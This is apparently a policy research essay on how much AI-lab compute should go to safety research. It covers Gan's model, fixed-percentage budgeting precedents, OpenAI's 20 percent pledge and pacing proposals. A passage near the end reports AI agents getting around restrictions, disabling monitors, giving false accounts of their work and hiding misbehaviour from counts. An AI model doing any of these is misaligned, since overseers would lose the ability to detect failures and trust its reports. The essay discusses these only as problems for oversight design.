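Safety research can have spillovers that improve capabilities. Gan assumes that each chip used for safety research contributes a fifth as much to capabilities as a chip used for capability research. Extra safety compute then brings better models sooner, so customers lose less service than the regulator allowed for. An informed regulator would use the difference to fund more safety research, while one that had to choose in advance would fund too little.

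Even when little is lost by choosing the division in advance, catastrophe can remain likely. If safety research were a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the probability of catastrophe would be 97.9 percent at full speed and 96.8 percent under the fixed division. Knowing the productivity beforehand would not lower the risk further, because no constant division within the regulator's limits does better.

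These comparisons also leave out plans that change over time. In the baseline, risk is 6.7 percentage points higher under the best constant share than under the best twelve-stage plan, so the regulator would gain much more from changing the plan over time than from learning how productive safety research is.

### How much depends on the inputs

Many of the most important inputs come from one worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that proposes ways to slow frontier AI. These include the 18-month takeoff period, the 75 percent risk at full speed, and a judgment that a much more cautious approach would lower that risk to 40 percent. Gan treats 40 percent as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match, which amounts to assuming that safety research works well.

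If the same pause lowered the risk to 30 percent, the twelve-stage plan would leave a 43 percent risk instead of 51 percent. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the plan would leave a 58 percent risk. The break-even customer share would stay between 62 and 64.5 percent in both cases, so the assumed effect of the pause affects the final risk much more than it affects whether customers or capability research should give up the compute.

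Gan assumes, without a measurement to support it, that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. This assumption has a larger effect on whether customers or capability research should give up the compute. In the baseline, raising the safety share from 5 to 14.77 percent speeds up learning by 36 percent. If nine tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, the same increase would speed it up by only 7 percent. Extra time would then be worth more than extra chips, so the compute should come from capability research regardless of how much customers could later use.

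Taking compute from customers could also reduce what the lab learns from deployment, since it would have less customer use to study. The model leaves out this effect, and including it would increase the estimated loss from taking customers' compute.

Another assumption of the model is that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under control can help align its successors. That depends on being able to trust AI with alignment research. If state risk continued afterward at a quarter of its final rate, and fell as safety knowledge grew, the probability of catastrophe at full speed would be 95.6 percent, and a constant 14.5 percent safety share would lower it only to 84.7 percent. If state risk continued at its full final rate, the probability would be above 99 percent with or without the extra safety work.

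Even then, the break-even customer share would rise only to about 66 percent, because continuing danger makes extra safety knowledge more valuable whether the compute comes from customers or from capability research. Continuing danger would also somewhat weaken the case for spending early, since late discoveries could still prevent harm. But in Gan's baseline, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute would still fall over time.

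## Fixed-percentage rules in other industries

In Gan's model, a regulator usually loses little by fixing safety's share of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. Companies and governments have budgeted by fixed percentages for decades, and some of their rules have lasted long enough for us to see how they work in practice.

Fixed-percentage rules come in three types. An input floor reserves a minimum amount of money, time or compute for one purpose. A cap limits other work so that some resources remain. A trigger moves resources only when measured failures exceed a set level.

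### Why companies budget by percentage

Research may take five years or more to produce revenue. *Planning Your Firm's R&D Investment* (Hartmann, Myers and Rosenbloom, 2006) reports that technology chiefs have little quantitative help in working out the best total to spend on research and development (R&D). Large firms instead combine several methods. They fit R&D into the year's profit plan, compare themselves with competitors, add up the cost of planned products, and set aside a little for speculative work. When R&D competes with other costs in the current year, the profit plan usually determines the R&D budget.

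Companies commonly measure their research budgets by R&D intensity, which is R&D spending as a percentage of sales. In the 1990s, Xerox kept its R&D intensity roughly constant from year to year and compared it with that of competitors. Its business groups and research laboratories began discussing their plans in March, the finance chief and the strategy office proposed spending limits at midyear, and the chief executive closed the budget in December. Interviews with executives at IBM and Lucent suggested that their companies budgeted in much the same way.

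A fixed percentage is simple to apply and easy to compare with a rival's. It also gives long-term work some protection from yearly bargaining, in which a manager defending a seven-year project against a product that ships in spring will often lose. That protection was weak at Xerox, where research budgets followed revenue and the company could change the R&D budget again during the year if quarterly results were disappointing. A fall in sales could therefore lead to cuts in the research meant to restore them.

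Speculative research typically gets 0.25 to 0.5 percent of revenue. At a company that spends 5 percent of revenue on R&D, that is 5 to 10 percent of the R&D budget.

Hartmann and colleagues propose a way to connect the percentage to results. They define R&D Gain as the lifetime revenue of the products launched in a year, divided by what the company spent to develop them. If revenue grows at a constant rate *g*, then approximately:

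Gain × R&D intensity = (1 + g)^T

T is the number of years between the peak of spending on a product and the peak of its revenue. In the paper's example, Gain is 15 and T is 6.9 years, so a company that spends 6.7 percent of sales on R&D would not grow, and one that wants to grow by 5 percent a year would need to spend about 9.3 percent.

An alignment team has no revenue to put into such a formula. Gain is also an average return, so the formula assumes that extra spending will work as well as past spending did. A lab that used the formula for safety research would introduce the same bias as one that divides each team's results by its compute.

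### How stable the percentages are

U.S. drug companies spent 19.8 percent of sales on R&D in 2000, according to official statistics that Hartmann and colleagues reproduce. The share was 17.8 percent in 2023, according to *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, a release from NCSES, the government's science statistics agency. For makers of semiconductors and other electronic components, it rose from 7.4 to 25.8 percent over the same period. Software publishers spent about 13 percent in 2021, less than either drug companies or chipmakers that year. The surveys differ somewhat in coverage, which could explain small changes but probably not the increase for chipmakers. The ratio can also rise without any increase in research if sales fall.

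Individual businesses change their percentages slowly. *Business Unit Strategy and Changes in the Product R&D Budget* found that growing businesses adjusted their R&D in response to competition and changes in strategy, while mature ones kept it stable even when competitors changed theirs. Yan Chen of the Stevens Institute of Technology told R&D Today that firms with a target for R&D intensity usually move toward it gradually and never quite reach it.

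A stable percentage may therefore reflect habit more than a judgment about returns. Matching competitors doesn't solve this because, as R&D World points out, their figures don't show how much a company should spend. Suppose five labs devote 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent of their research compute to safety, and each then moves to the group's average. All five end up at 6 percent, even if the right share is 3 percent or 30 percent.

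Companies compare their computer security budgets in a similar way, usually as a share of spending on information technology. Surveys commonly put this share between 5 and 15 percent, and their estimates vary partly because they count different things as security. The Gordon-Loeb model does not support any such figure, since it limits security spending to a fraction of the expected loss.

It is hard to tell from such surveys whether spending a larger share of the technology budget on security reduces breaches. Banks attract more attacks than most companies and so have more reason to spend on security, which means they could have both a higher share and more breaches even if the spending helped. A company may also raise its share because of a breach, or discover more breaches after buying better detection. A company that cuts the rest of its technology budget raises its security share without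 becoming safer. A useful comparison would follow similar companies over time and count attacks as well as breaches. Comparisons of AI labs would have the same problems. For example, a lab that spends more on monitoring will probably find and report more misbehavior by its models.

### The genome project's 5 percent

The closest precedent for an alignment set-aside comes from the Human Genome Project, the international effort from 1990 to 2003 to map and sequence human DNA. In October 1988 James Watson, who led the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced at a press conference that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's effects on society. This research became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications.

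ELSI grants started at 3 percent of the annual budget of NIH's genome center and reached 5 percent in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The Department of Energy, the other main US sponsor of the Human Genome Project, set aside 3 percent after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress made the NIH share a legal minimum. The U.S. Code still requires "not less than 5 percent", though the director can get a one-year exemption by certifying to Congress that too few ethics proposals qualify for funding.

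The center later became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). It applies the 5 percent to its extramural research budget, which pays for work at universities and other outside institutions:

| Year | Extramural research budget | ELSI budget | ELSI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $391 million | $21 million | 5.37% |
| 2019 | $405 million | $21 million | 5.19% |
| 2020 | $430 million | $22 million | 5.12% |
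| 2021 | $437 million | $23 million | 5.26% |

The rule has worked as an input floor should, letting the ELSI program grow with the science without a new argument each year. Its funding rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in fiscal 2023; the 2023 figure comes from ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). But in the four years shown, the institute never gave ELSI much more than the minimum, so the rule also worked almost as a cap.

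Watson named a figure before there was a body of ELSI research to estimate returns from, and other countries then chose similar figures. The Dutch government earmarked 4 percent of a genomics program in 2001, and the Netherlands Genomics Initiative allocated 5 percent in 2004. Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programs allocate 2 to 5 percent. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence that any of them is right.

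NHGRI's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000) assessed the results of this spending. By the end of fiscal 1999, the two agencies had spent more than $76 million on over 285 research and education projects. The reviewers thought that some early projects had done little beyond identifying issues and starting discussion among specialists. They gave more credit to later work, including a model law on genetic privacy that had directly influenced state legislatures and a research consortium that had helped produce guidance for people with an inherited risk of cancer. They also found that neither agency could effectively track what a project produced after its grant ended, so nobody could calculate the return on the spending.

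Dolan and colleagues list later achievements, including contributions to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 and to a report that became evidence in the Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics' gene patents. But Congress and the courts had many other sources of advice, and Dolan worked at a center that the ELSI program funds. The evidence better supports the simpler claim that guaranteed money created a research field where almost none had existed.

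The Human Genome Project's 5 percent set-aside for studying the consequences of sequencing did not make that research independent. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioral genetics, and Lori Andrews, who chaired the program's advisory working group, resigned in protest. Andrews also reported that Watson had said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily took over as chair, called it absurd to spend 95 percent on sequencing and 5 percent on its consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?"

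Collins and a Department of Energy official commissioned an outside review. In NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*, the reviewers noted serious concerns about the working group's lack of resources and independence. They recommended keeping ELSI grants inside the genome project, close to the science, and moving public policy to a separate committee under the health secretary. They also doubted that a wholly independent critique of government research was possible inside the government. The working group's remaining members resigned, and the group had stopped work by 1997.

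The legal minimum has outlasted these disputes. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) counts more than 600 funded projects in 35 years. A legal minimum protects the budget, but researchers still have to be able to find the money and apply for it. According to the same report, the program had lost its institute's communications staff and could not update its website, and its advisers thought it essential to tell researchers that money was still available.

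The most important limit of this precedent for alignment is that ELSI researchers had no power over the sequencing. They could study its consequences and propose laws, but their findings did not automatically slow the project. A lab could likewise guarantee alignment a share of its compute and ignore what its alignment researchers found.

### Reserved time at 3M and capped routine work at Google

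The manufacturer 3M lets employees spend up to 15 percent of their working hours on projects they choose, a practice the company traces to 1948. The most commonly cited success is the Post-it note, which began when Art Fry, a 3M scientist, used a colleague's weak adhesive to keep bookmarks in place.

One famous product is poor evidence for the rule, since 3M has employed thousands of researchers and some of them would have pursued their ideas anyway. In 1988 the company also began tracking the percentage of its revenue that comes from new products, which the trade magazine Machine Design calls the Vitality Index. This measure gave managers a reason to tolerate side projects and helped 3M notice if the free time and the rest of its research had stopped producing anything.

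Employees are allowed, but not required, to use the 15 percent, so the rule is weaker than a floor. An employee with an urgent deadline might never use it. If all 800 of the invented lab's researchers outside safety spent 15 percent of their time on alignment projects, the lab would gain the equivalent of 120 safety researchers, on top of the present 200. At the current 150 chips per safety researcher, they would also need 18,000 more chips. Without those, many could do only theory or very small experiments.

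Google limits routine operational work to 50 percent of the time of its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as search and email running. They should spend the rest on engineering that makes the services more reliable or eliminates routine tasks. If a team of ten has enough routine work for seven people, managers can send two people's worth back to the developers who built the service, which gives those developers a reason to build services that need less attention.

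Safety teams at AI labs could use such a cap, because urgent work can also take their time away from research. Suppose the invented lab assigns 150 of its 200 safety staff to testing new models, running monitors and investigating incidents. A 50 percent cap would double the staff left for research, from 50 to 100, and product teams would have to take on some of the testing. The cap would be harmful, though, if nobody else could do the work well and the lab released models with less testing.

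A cap on capability research, by contrast, determines only where resources can't go. In Dean and Larsen's example of a paced lab, far more of the freed compute goes to customers than to research with little effect on capability. A regulator who wants more alignment research would also have to set a minimum for it.

### Google's error budget

Google's best-known reliability rule shifts effort according to results. A speaker in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* explains that the rule starts from an idea of Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded site reliability engineering at Google: 100 percent is the wrong reliability target for almost any service. Perfect reliability would leave no room for new features, since any change can break something. A team therefore agrees on a target below 100 percent, called a service level objective, and the failures this target permits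 are the team's error budget.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is Google's template, written for an invented online game. The target is that 99.9 percent of requests succeed over four weeks. If players send a million requests in that time, the budget is 1,000 errors. If the requests arrive evenly, a complete outage of 40 minutes uses up the budget.

While the service meets its target, developers can release new versions every day. If it exceeds its budget for the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs until the service meets its target again. The halt reduces a main cause of failures, since changes account for roughly 70 percent of outages, according to Thurgood.

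Under the policy, the team must work on reliability if its own code or procedures caused the excess, but it may continue with new features if the cause was a company-wide network problem. An incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget, in this example a total outage of about eight minutes, requires a written investigation and at least one top-priority repair. If people disagree about the calculation or what to do next, the chief technology officer decides.

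The 0.1 percent in this rule is a failure rate, so it doesn't fix any share of staff or money. A reliable service might need almost no extra reliability work for a year, while an unreliable one might take all its developers' time for a month. The team doesn't have to estimate the best share in advance, but it does have to know how many failures are acceptable. Under Google's *Implementing SLOs*, everyone with a stake in the service has to agree to that target, the people responsible have to believe they can meet it, the organization has to commit in writing to act on the budget, and there has to be a process for revising the target.

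Google Cloud (2018) acknowledges that a strict halt may not be acceptable in practice when a single large outage uses up a month's budget in one day, since releases would then freeze for a month. It suggests at least releasing far less often so that engineers can fix the causes. In another Google Cloud example, reliability engineers block releases when the budget has run out and nobody has found the root cause. This guidance doesn't show how often teams at Google actually stop releases or how much reliability improves when they do.

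### Percentage cuts at Texas City

Companies also use round percentages to cut costs, and the history of BP's refinery in Texas City shows how dangerous this can be. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit after maintenance overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Faulty instruments did not show them how full it was. Liquid shot out of a 1950s vent stack that had no flare to burn it off safely, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

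BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. That year its chief executive told business units to cut cash costs by at least 25 percent from their 1998 level by 2001. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), one refinery's leader thought such a large cut was unsafe after years of earlier reductions and refused to make all of it. Texas City came close to the target, with inflation-adjusted fixed costs falling by 23 percent in a year. Capital spending to keep the plant safe and meet legal requirements fell by 45 percent. Inspection staff, training courses and fire drills were also cut.

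In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked for another 25 percent reduction for 2005. The refinery's manager argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored. BP never formally reviewed how either round of cuts would affect safety.

The board concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. BP disputed this, and a spokesperson said the company's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as root causes, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. But in 2002 an internal BP analysis had tied the refinery's poor condition to a decade of lower maintenance spending. The board also blamed tired operators, poor training, frequent changes of management and a failure to act on earlier incidents.

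BP measured safety at Texas City, but it rewarded managers for the wrong measure. The bonus plan gave cost categories a weight of 50 percent and safety 10 percent, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recorded injuries. That rate was a third of the industry average, but it left out deaths and mostly reflected accidents such as falls, which have little to do with explosions. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other releases from equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. BP tracked these figures but set no limit at which it would shut down a unit or restore its budget. Eight days before the explosion, a refinery business plan warned that the site would likely kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

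The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, had made only one planned process-safety inspection of BP's Texas City refinery, in 1998, before the explosion there in 2005. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 violations in its most serious class and fined BP $21 million. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) asked OSHA to inspect refineries more often and to make companies assess the safety effects of budget cuts, mergers and reorganizations.

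A fixed safety share would not have prevented this kind of decline. If the invented lab cut its research compute by 25 percent and kept safety at 6 percent of it, the safety team would go from 30,000 chips to 22,500, while the models already in use would be just as dangerous. A better floor for a shrinking lab would be 6 percent of research compute or last year's safety compute, whichever is larger.

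### What each rule would need to work for alignment

| Rule | Known standard of safety | Observable failures | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input floor | Needed only to choose the number well | Not needed to apply the rule | What counts as safety work, and the total |
| Cap on other work | Needed only to choose the number well | Not needed to apply the rule | All the capped work, including work done elsewhere |
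| Trigger | Needed to set the limit | Needed, and often enough to count | Whether the lab reports failures and then acts |

An input floor is the easiest rule to transfer, since a lab can reserve compute without knowing how safe its models are. But the lab can meet the floor for years without learning whether the amount is enough. Guaranteed funding also did not make the genome program independent, because the institute being studied ran the program and helped choose its evaluators, even though Congress fixed the percentage. An alignment floor would be more useful if someone outside the lab's management could publish the results and help decide which projects to fund.

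A trigger requires much more. Google sees plenty of errors and can count them within minutes, and an error in a game does little harm. An AI catastrophe would be rare and irreversible. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, but the true chance at some lab is 1 in 100. The lab would still have about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, so the regulator could not tell from a clean record that the risk was ten times too high.

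The trigger would therefore have to be based on the smaller failures that come before large ones, as leaks did at Texas City. A lab could count the times its agents get around a restriction, disable a monitor or give a false account of their work. Several labs have already found such cases. But nobody knows how the number of small failures relates to the chance of a catastrophe, so any limit would be partly arbitrary. A model that hides its misbehavior well would also lower the count, which could falsely reassure the lab, much as the low injury rate at Texas City reassured BP's executives.

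People can hide failures too. The refinery's own plan listed the risk that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. Staff at an AI lab would be at least as tempted to hide failures, since one more report could halt a training run. Google's servers record most errors automatically, but at a lab someone has to decide whether an agent broke a rule or misunderstood an instruction. An outside body would need to inspect the logs before an accident as well as after one.

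A halt also works best when engineers know how to repair what failed. A Google team that stops releasing features can usually trace an outage to a particular change and reverse it. Alignment researchers may not know why a model deceived its overseers, and giving them another 50,000 chips for a month may not help them find out. The halt would still keep the lab from building a stronger model in the meantime.

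A lab could combine a guaranteed minimum with a trigger. The minimum would support research that takes years and produces no failures to count, and the trigger would add compute when monitoring finds problems. At the invented lab, safety might always get 10 percent of research compute, or 50,000 chips. It might get another 50,000 from capability research whenever serious violations by the lab's agents exceeded a published limit over four weeks. The lab should never cut the first 50,000 after a month with few reported violations, because the monitors may have missed some.

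## Percentage pledges and proposals for AI labs

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Since then, scientists and policy researchers have proposed minimum shares from 5 percent to a third.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI announced its 20 percent pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), along with a new team to do much of the work. The Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, aimed to solve the main technical problems of alignment within four years. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to expand that system's work. This plan could require a lot of compute, but OpenAI gave no calculation for the 20 percent figure.

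OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

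The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. They also said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. A reserved share is supposed to give a team its compute without anyone having to win those arguments.

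The 25-person team may not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute well. That would be a good reason to increase its allocation gradually, but a poor reason to refuse specific requests when the team was so far below its promised share. The refusals don't prove that the safety experiments were the best use of the chips, but the pledge was meant to settle that question in advance.

In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI described the promise differently, writing that it had committed the compute to AI safety "over a multi-year period" and that this was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The original announcement gives this some support, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. However, the 2023 promise was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI said the new team's work would add to its existing work on misuse,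 bias and the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts, OpenAI could meet part of the pledge without starting anything new.

Kahn's reporting is strong evidence that the Superalignment team did not get the compute it expected. It does not show how much OpenAI as a whole spent on alignment, and the pledge's four years run until July 2027. So OpenAI may still be able to keep the pledge on a literal reading, even though it disbanded the team most people thought the pledge was for.

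### How much compute the pledge promised

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. A South China Morning Post headline made the pledge sound larger by reporting that the effort would take a fifth of OpenAI's compute and omitting the 2023 limit.

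Suppose that compute triples every year, starting from the amount OpenAI had in 2023. The table converts each reading into a share of the compute that OpenAI would have in each year:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
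| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20% of current compute each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The largest reading of OpenAI's 2023 pledge requires 40 times as much compute as the smallest. The words "secured to date" make the largest reading less likely, though "secured" might include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 0.3 percent of its compute in the fourth year.

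Growth in compute also makes it easier to put off a pledge based on an earlier year's compute. If OpenAI owed 5 percent of its 2023 compute for each of four years and had provided nothing by the fourth, it could deliver all four years' worth by giving alignment all its compute for less than three days. At 20 percent a year, it would need about 11 days. But the researchers would have lost three years in which earlier results could have guided later experiments.

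### Calls for a third and for a tenth

Some scientists have asked for safety to receive a share of a lab's whole research budget, so that safety funding would grow with the lab. In the 2024 *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had made a similar appeal in October 2023. Some Chinese scientists have proposed lower figures, such as a tenth. But the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao supported both calls for a third, so the disagreement is not simply between countries.

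The case for a third relies mainly on how serious the risks are and how little research addresses them. Neither argument derives the fraction from an estimate of what the money would achieve. Under the simple formula for equal marginal returns, s = b/(a + b), a one-third share is best if a 1 percent increase in capability research adds twice as much value as a 1 percent increase in safety research, and a one-tenth share is best if it adds nine times as much. Nobody has measured this ratio, so both numbers are better read as judgments about how far labs should move from their present shares.

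A percentage of the research budget is more flexible than a percentage of compute, because a lab can spend the money on whatever is scarce. The invented lab spends about $9.8 billion a year on research chips and researchers, so a third would be about $3.3 billion, compared with $725 million now. If it lacked alignment researchers more than chips, it could spend much of the difference on hiring and training. But "safety and ethical use" is broad enough that a lab could count work on privacy or biased answers, which may be worthwhile but does little to align very capable models.

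### Minimum shares for safety and customers

The AI Futures Project made a more detailed proposal in August 2026, in *How to pace the US frontier*. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the US government require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. They present the numbers as examples. The limit on capability research matters as much as the safety share, because their main aim is to slow capability progress.

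A 25 percent safety minimum would be hard to enforce if auditors had to decide which research was really about safety. Lifland and colleagues would instead require companies to publish, by default, the code and results of all work done on the safety compute. Companies could withhold certain code with auditors' advance approval, such as code that would reveal a model's design. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefits with every competitor, so it would have much less reason to cheat. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

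A lab that has to publish everything may keep its best models and production code out of its safety experiments, and the results may then not apply to the systems that matter most. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. They would adjust the publication rules until the work produced safety progress without much capability progress, then raise the minimum to about 25 percent. They also recommend that companies and the government start testing a minimum of 5 to 20 percent now.

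Alternatively, the safety research could stay private if auditors checked that it was safety research and estimated how much any capability discoveries would be worth to the company. The government would then adjust the minimum accordingly. This would protect useful secrets but require the difficult judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

The customer minimum also needs rules to prevent evasion. A lab could hire another company to generate training data with the lab's model, count that as customer service, and then buy the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. Lifland and colleagues would ban labs from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on data from customer use, which would be a major change for companies that now do so.

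Other proposals restrict only capability research. Dean and Larsen would cap it at about 15 percent of compute and let the company decide how to use the rest. The table compares these rules at the invented lab, using the square-root assumption and keeping total compute constant.

| Rule | Safety chips | Capability chips | Speed of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present division | 30,000 | 470,000 | 100% |
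| A tenth of research compute for safety | 50,000 | 450,000 | 98% |
| A third of research compute for safety | 167,000 | 333,000 | 84% |
| Capability research capped at 15% of all compute | No minimum | 150,000 | 56% |
| 70% for customers and 25% for safety | 250,000 | 50,000 | 33% |

The AI Futures Project's 25 percent is a share of all compute, so it can require more than the scientists' third despite being a lower percentage. Under the project's rule, the lab would use five sixths of its research chips for safety. The starting minimum of 5 percent would provide 50,000 chips for safety, the same number as a tenth of research compute.

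The last row also omits spillovers. Lifland and colleagues assume in their own modeling that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research. At the invented lab, this would raise the speed from 33 to 46 percent of its present level.

Lifland and colleagues point out that under any constant share, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak, but time is more valuable later, when the dangers are greater and better models can help with alignment. In August they judged that the best system in principle would be a limit on each company's risk, assessed by outside experts. But a compute rule is easier to check, and a government would find it harder to use against one company, since it applies the same numbers to everyone.

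Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. By December 2026, Lifland was arguing for compute caps instead.

### Anthropic's voluntary steps and the law

Amodei called for slower capability progress in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always put a "substantial fraction" of its efforts into studying and reducing AI risks, but doesn't give a number. In Amodei's view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. Amodei argues that current models are much more useful to study, so an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

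The essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing. None of them specifies a share of spending. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes voluntary steps by Anthropic, which don't specify one either. Besides working with evaluators, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security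 and alignment. It also adopted the 14-day waiting period mentioned earlier as an experiment.

These steps might still increase the resources for alignment, since a delay gives safety researchers more time with existing models, but the effects are probably small. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though this estimate may be slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Six weeks is a long time in the competition between labs, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart.

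Anthropic can also change its voluntary steps whenever it likes. In a generally critical commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't. If Anthropic published the share of its resources that goes to safety, outsiders could more easily see whether safety was losing resources.

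No law appears to require AI labs to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, sets no minimum. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that no existing US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, so the government would probably have to rely on the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers to act without a new law. The reader adds that nobody has used such laws to slow a technology. Lifland and colleagues are more optimistic that the government could require pacing now, but they acknowledge that some of their proposals may need approval from Congress.

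### Arguments for and against a fixed minimum

The Superalignment team shows why a fixed minimum might be useful. Its budget came up for review every quarter, and over three months a product launch has more obvious benefits than research on models that don't exist yet. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. A minimum that managers can't reduce would protect the research when such pressure is greatest. In Gan's model, a lab also loses little by committing to a share before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research advances capabilities.

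Critics can reply that a guaranteed budget encourages waste. If the hypothetical lab gave safety a third of its research compute, its 200 safety researchers would have 5.6 times as many chips as now. Their output would rise by only about 70 percent if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, but it would nearly triple if the elasticity is 2. So a large compute minimum makes more sense if AI agents can do much of the research, or if the lab also hires more people.

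How much a mistaken minimum would cost depends on the risk. The table uses the earlier illustrative formula, with *a* and β both at 0.5, and a lab that would otherwise spend 5 percent of all its compute on safety. It gives the change in the total value of the lab's work if a minimum forces it to spend more:

| Risk at a 5% share | Minimum of a tenth | Minimum of a third |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2% | −16% |
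| 25% | +6% | About zero |
| 75% | +46% | +96% |

In this example, a minimum of a tenth of resources reduces value by 2 percent if the risk is low and increases it by much more if the risk is high. A minimum of a third is harder to defend unless the risk is above 25 percent. A smaller minimum would also make sense if safety research is less effective than assumed in the formula.

The relabelling problem described earlier is a more practical objection. Publication reduces it for projects with commercial value, but a lab could still fill the quota with easy, unimportant work, such as running the same routine test thousands of times and publishing every result. Auditors would have to ask both whether a project was safety research and whether safety researchers had wanted it.

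A minimum can also turn into a ceiling. The US genome institute never gave its ethics program much more than the 5 percent that the law required. At a lab, a finance manager could refuse a good safety proposal because the company had already met its public commitment. This is a reason to call the number a minimum in internal budgets too, and to publish how many safety requests the lab refused after reaching it. It is a weaker reason to have no minimum, because a lab that now spends 3 percent would do more safety research with a 10 percent minimum, even if it never spent more than that.

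A modest minimum, with room to spend more, seems easier to justify than a very large one. Labs could phase in a 25 percent share as models improve, as ptd proposes, though Gan's model implies spending more at the start.

### Terms of a checkable pledge

OpenAI's 2023 pledge left open nearly everything that an outsider would need to know to check it. The table suggests how a lab might fill the gaps:

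| Term | 2023 pledge | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment, later described as AI safety | Alignment research, with examples of work that counts and work that doesn't |
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | All research compute used that quarter, including rented and outside compute |
| Amount | 20 percent in total or each year | At least 10 percent every quarter |
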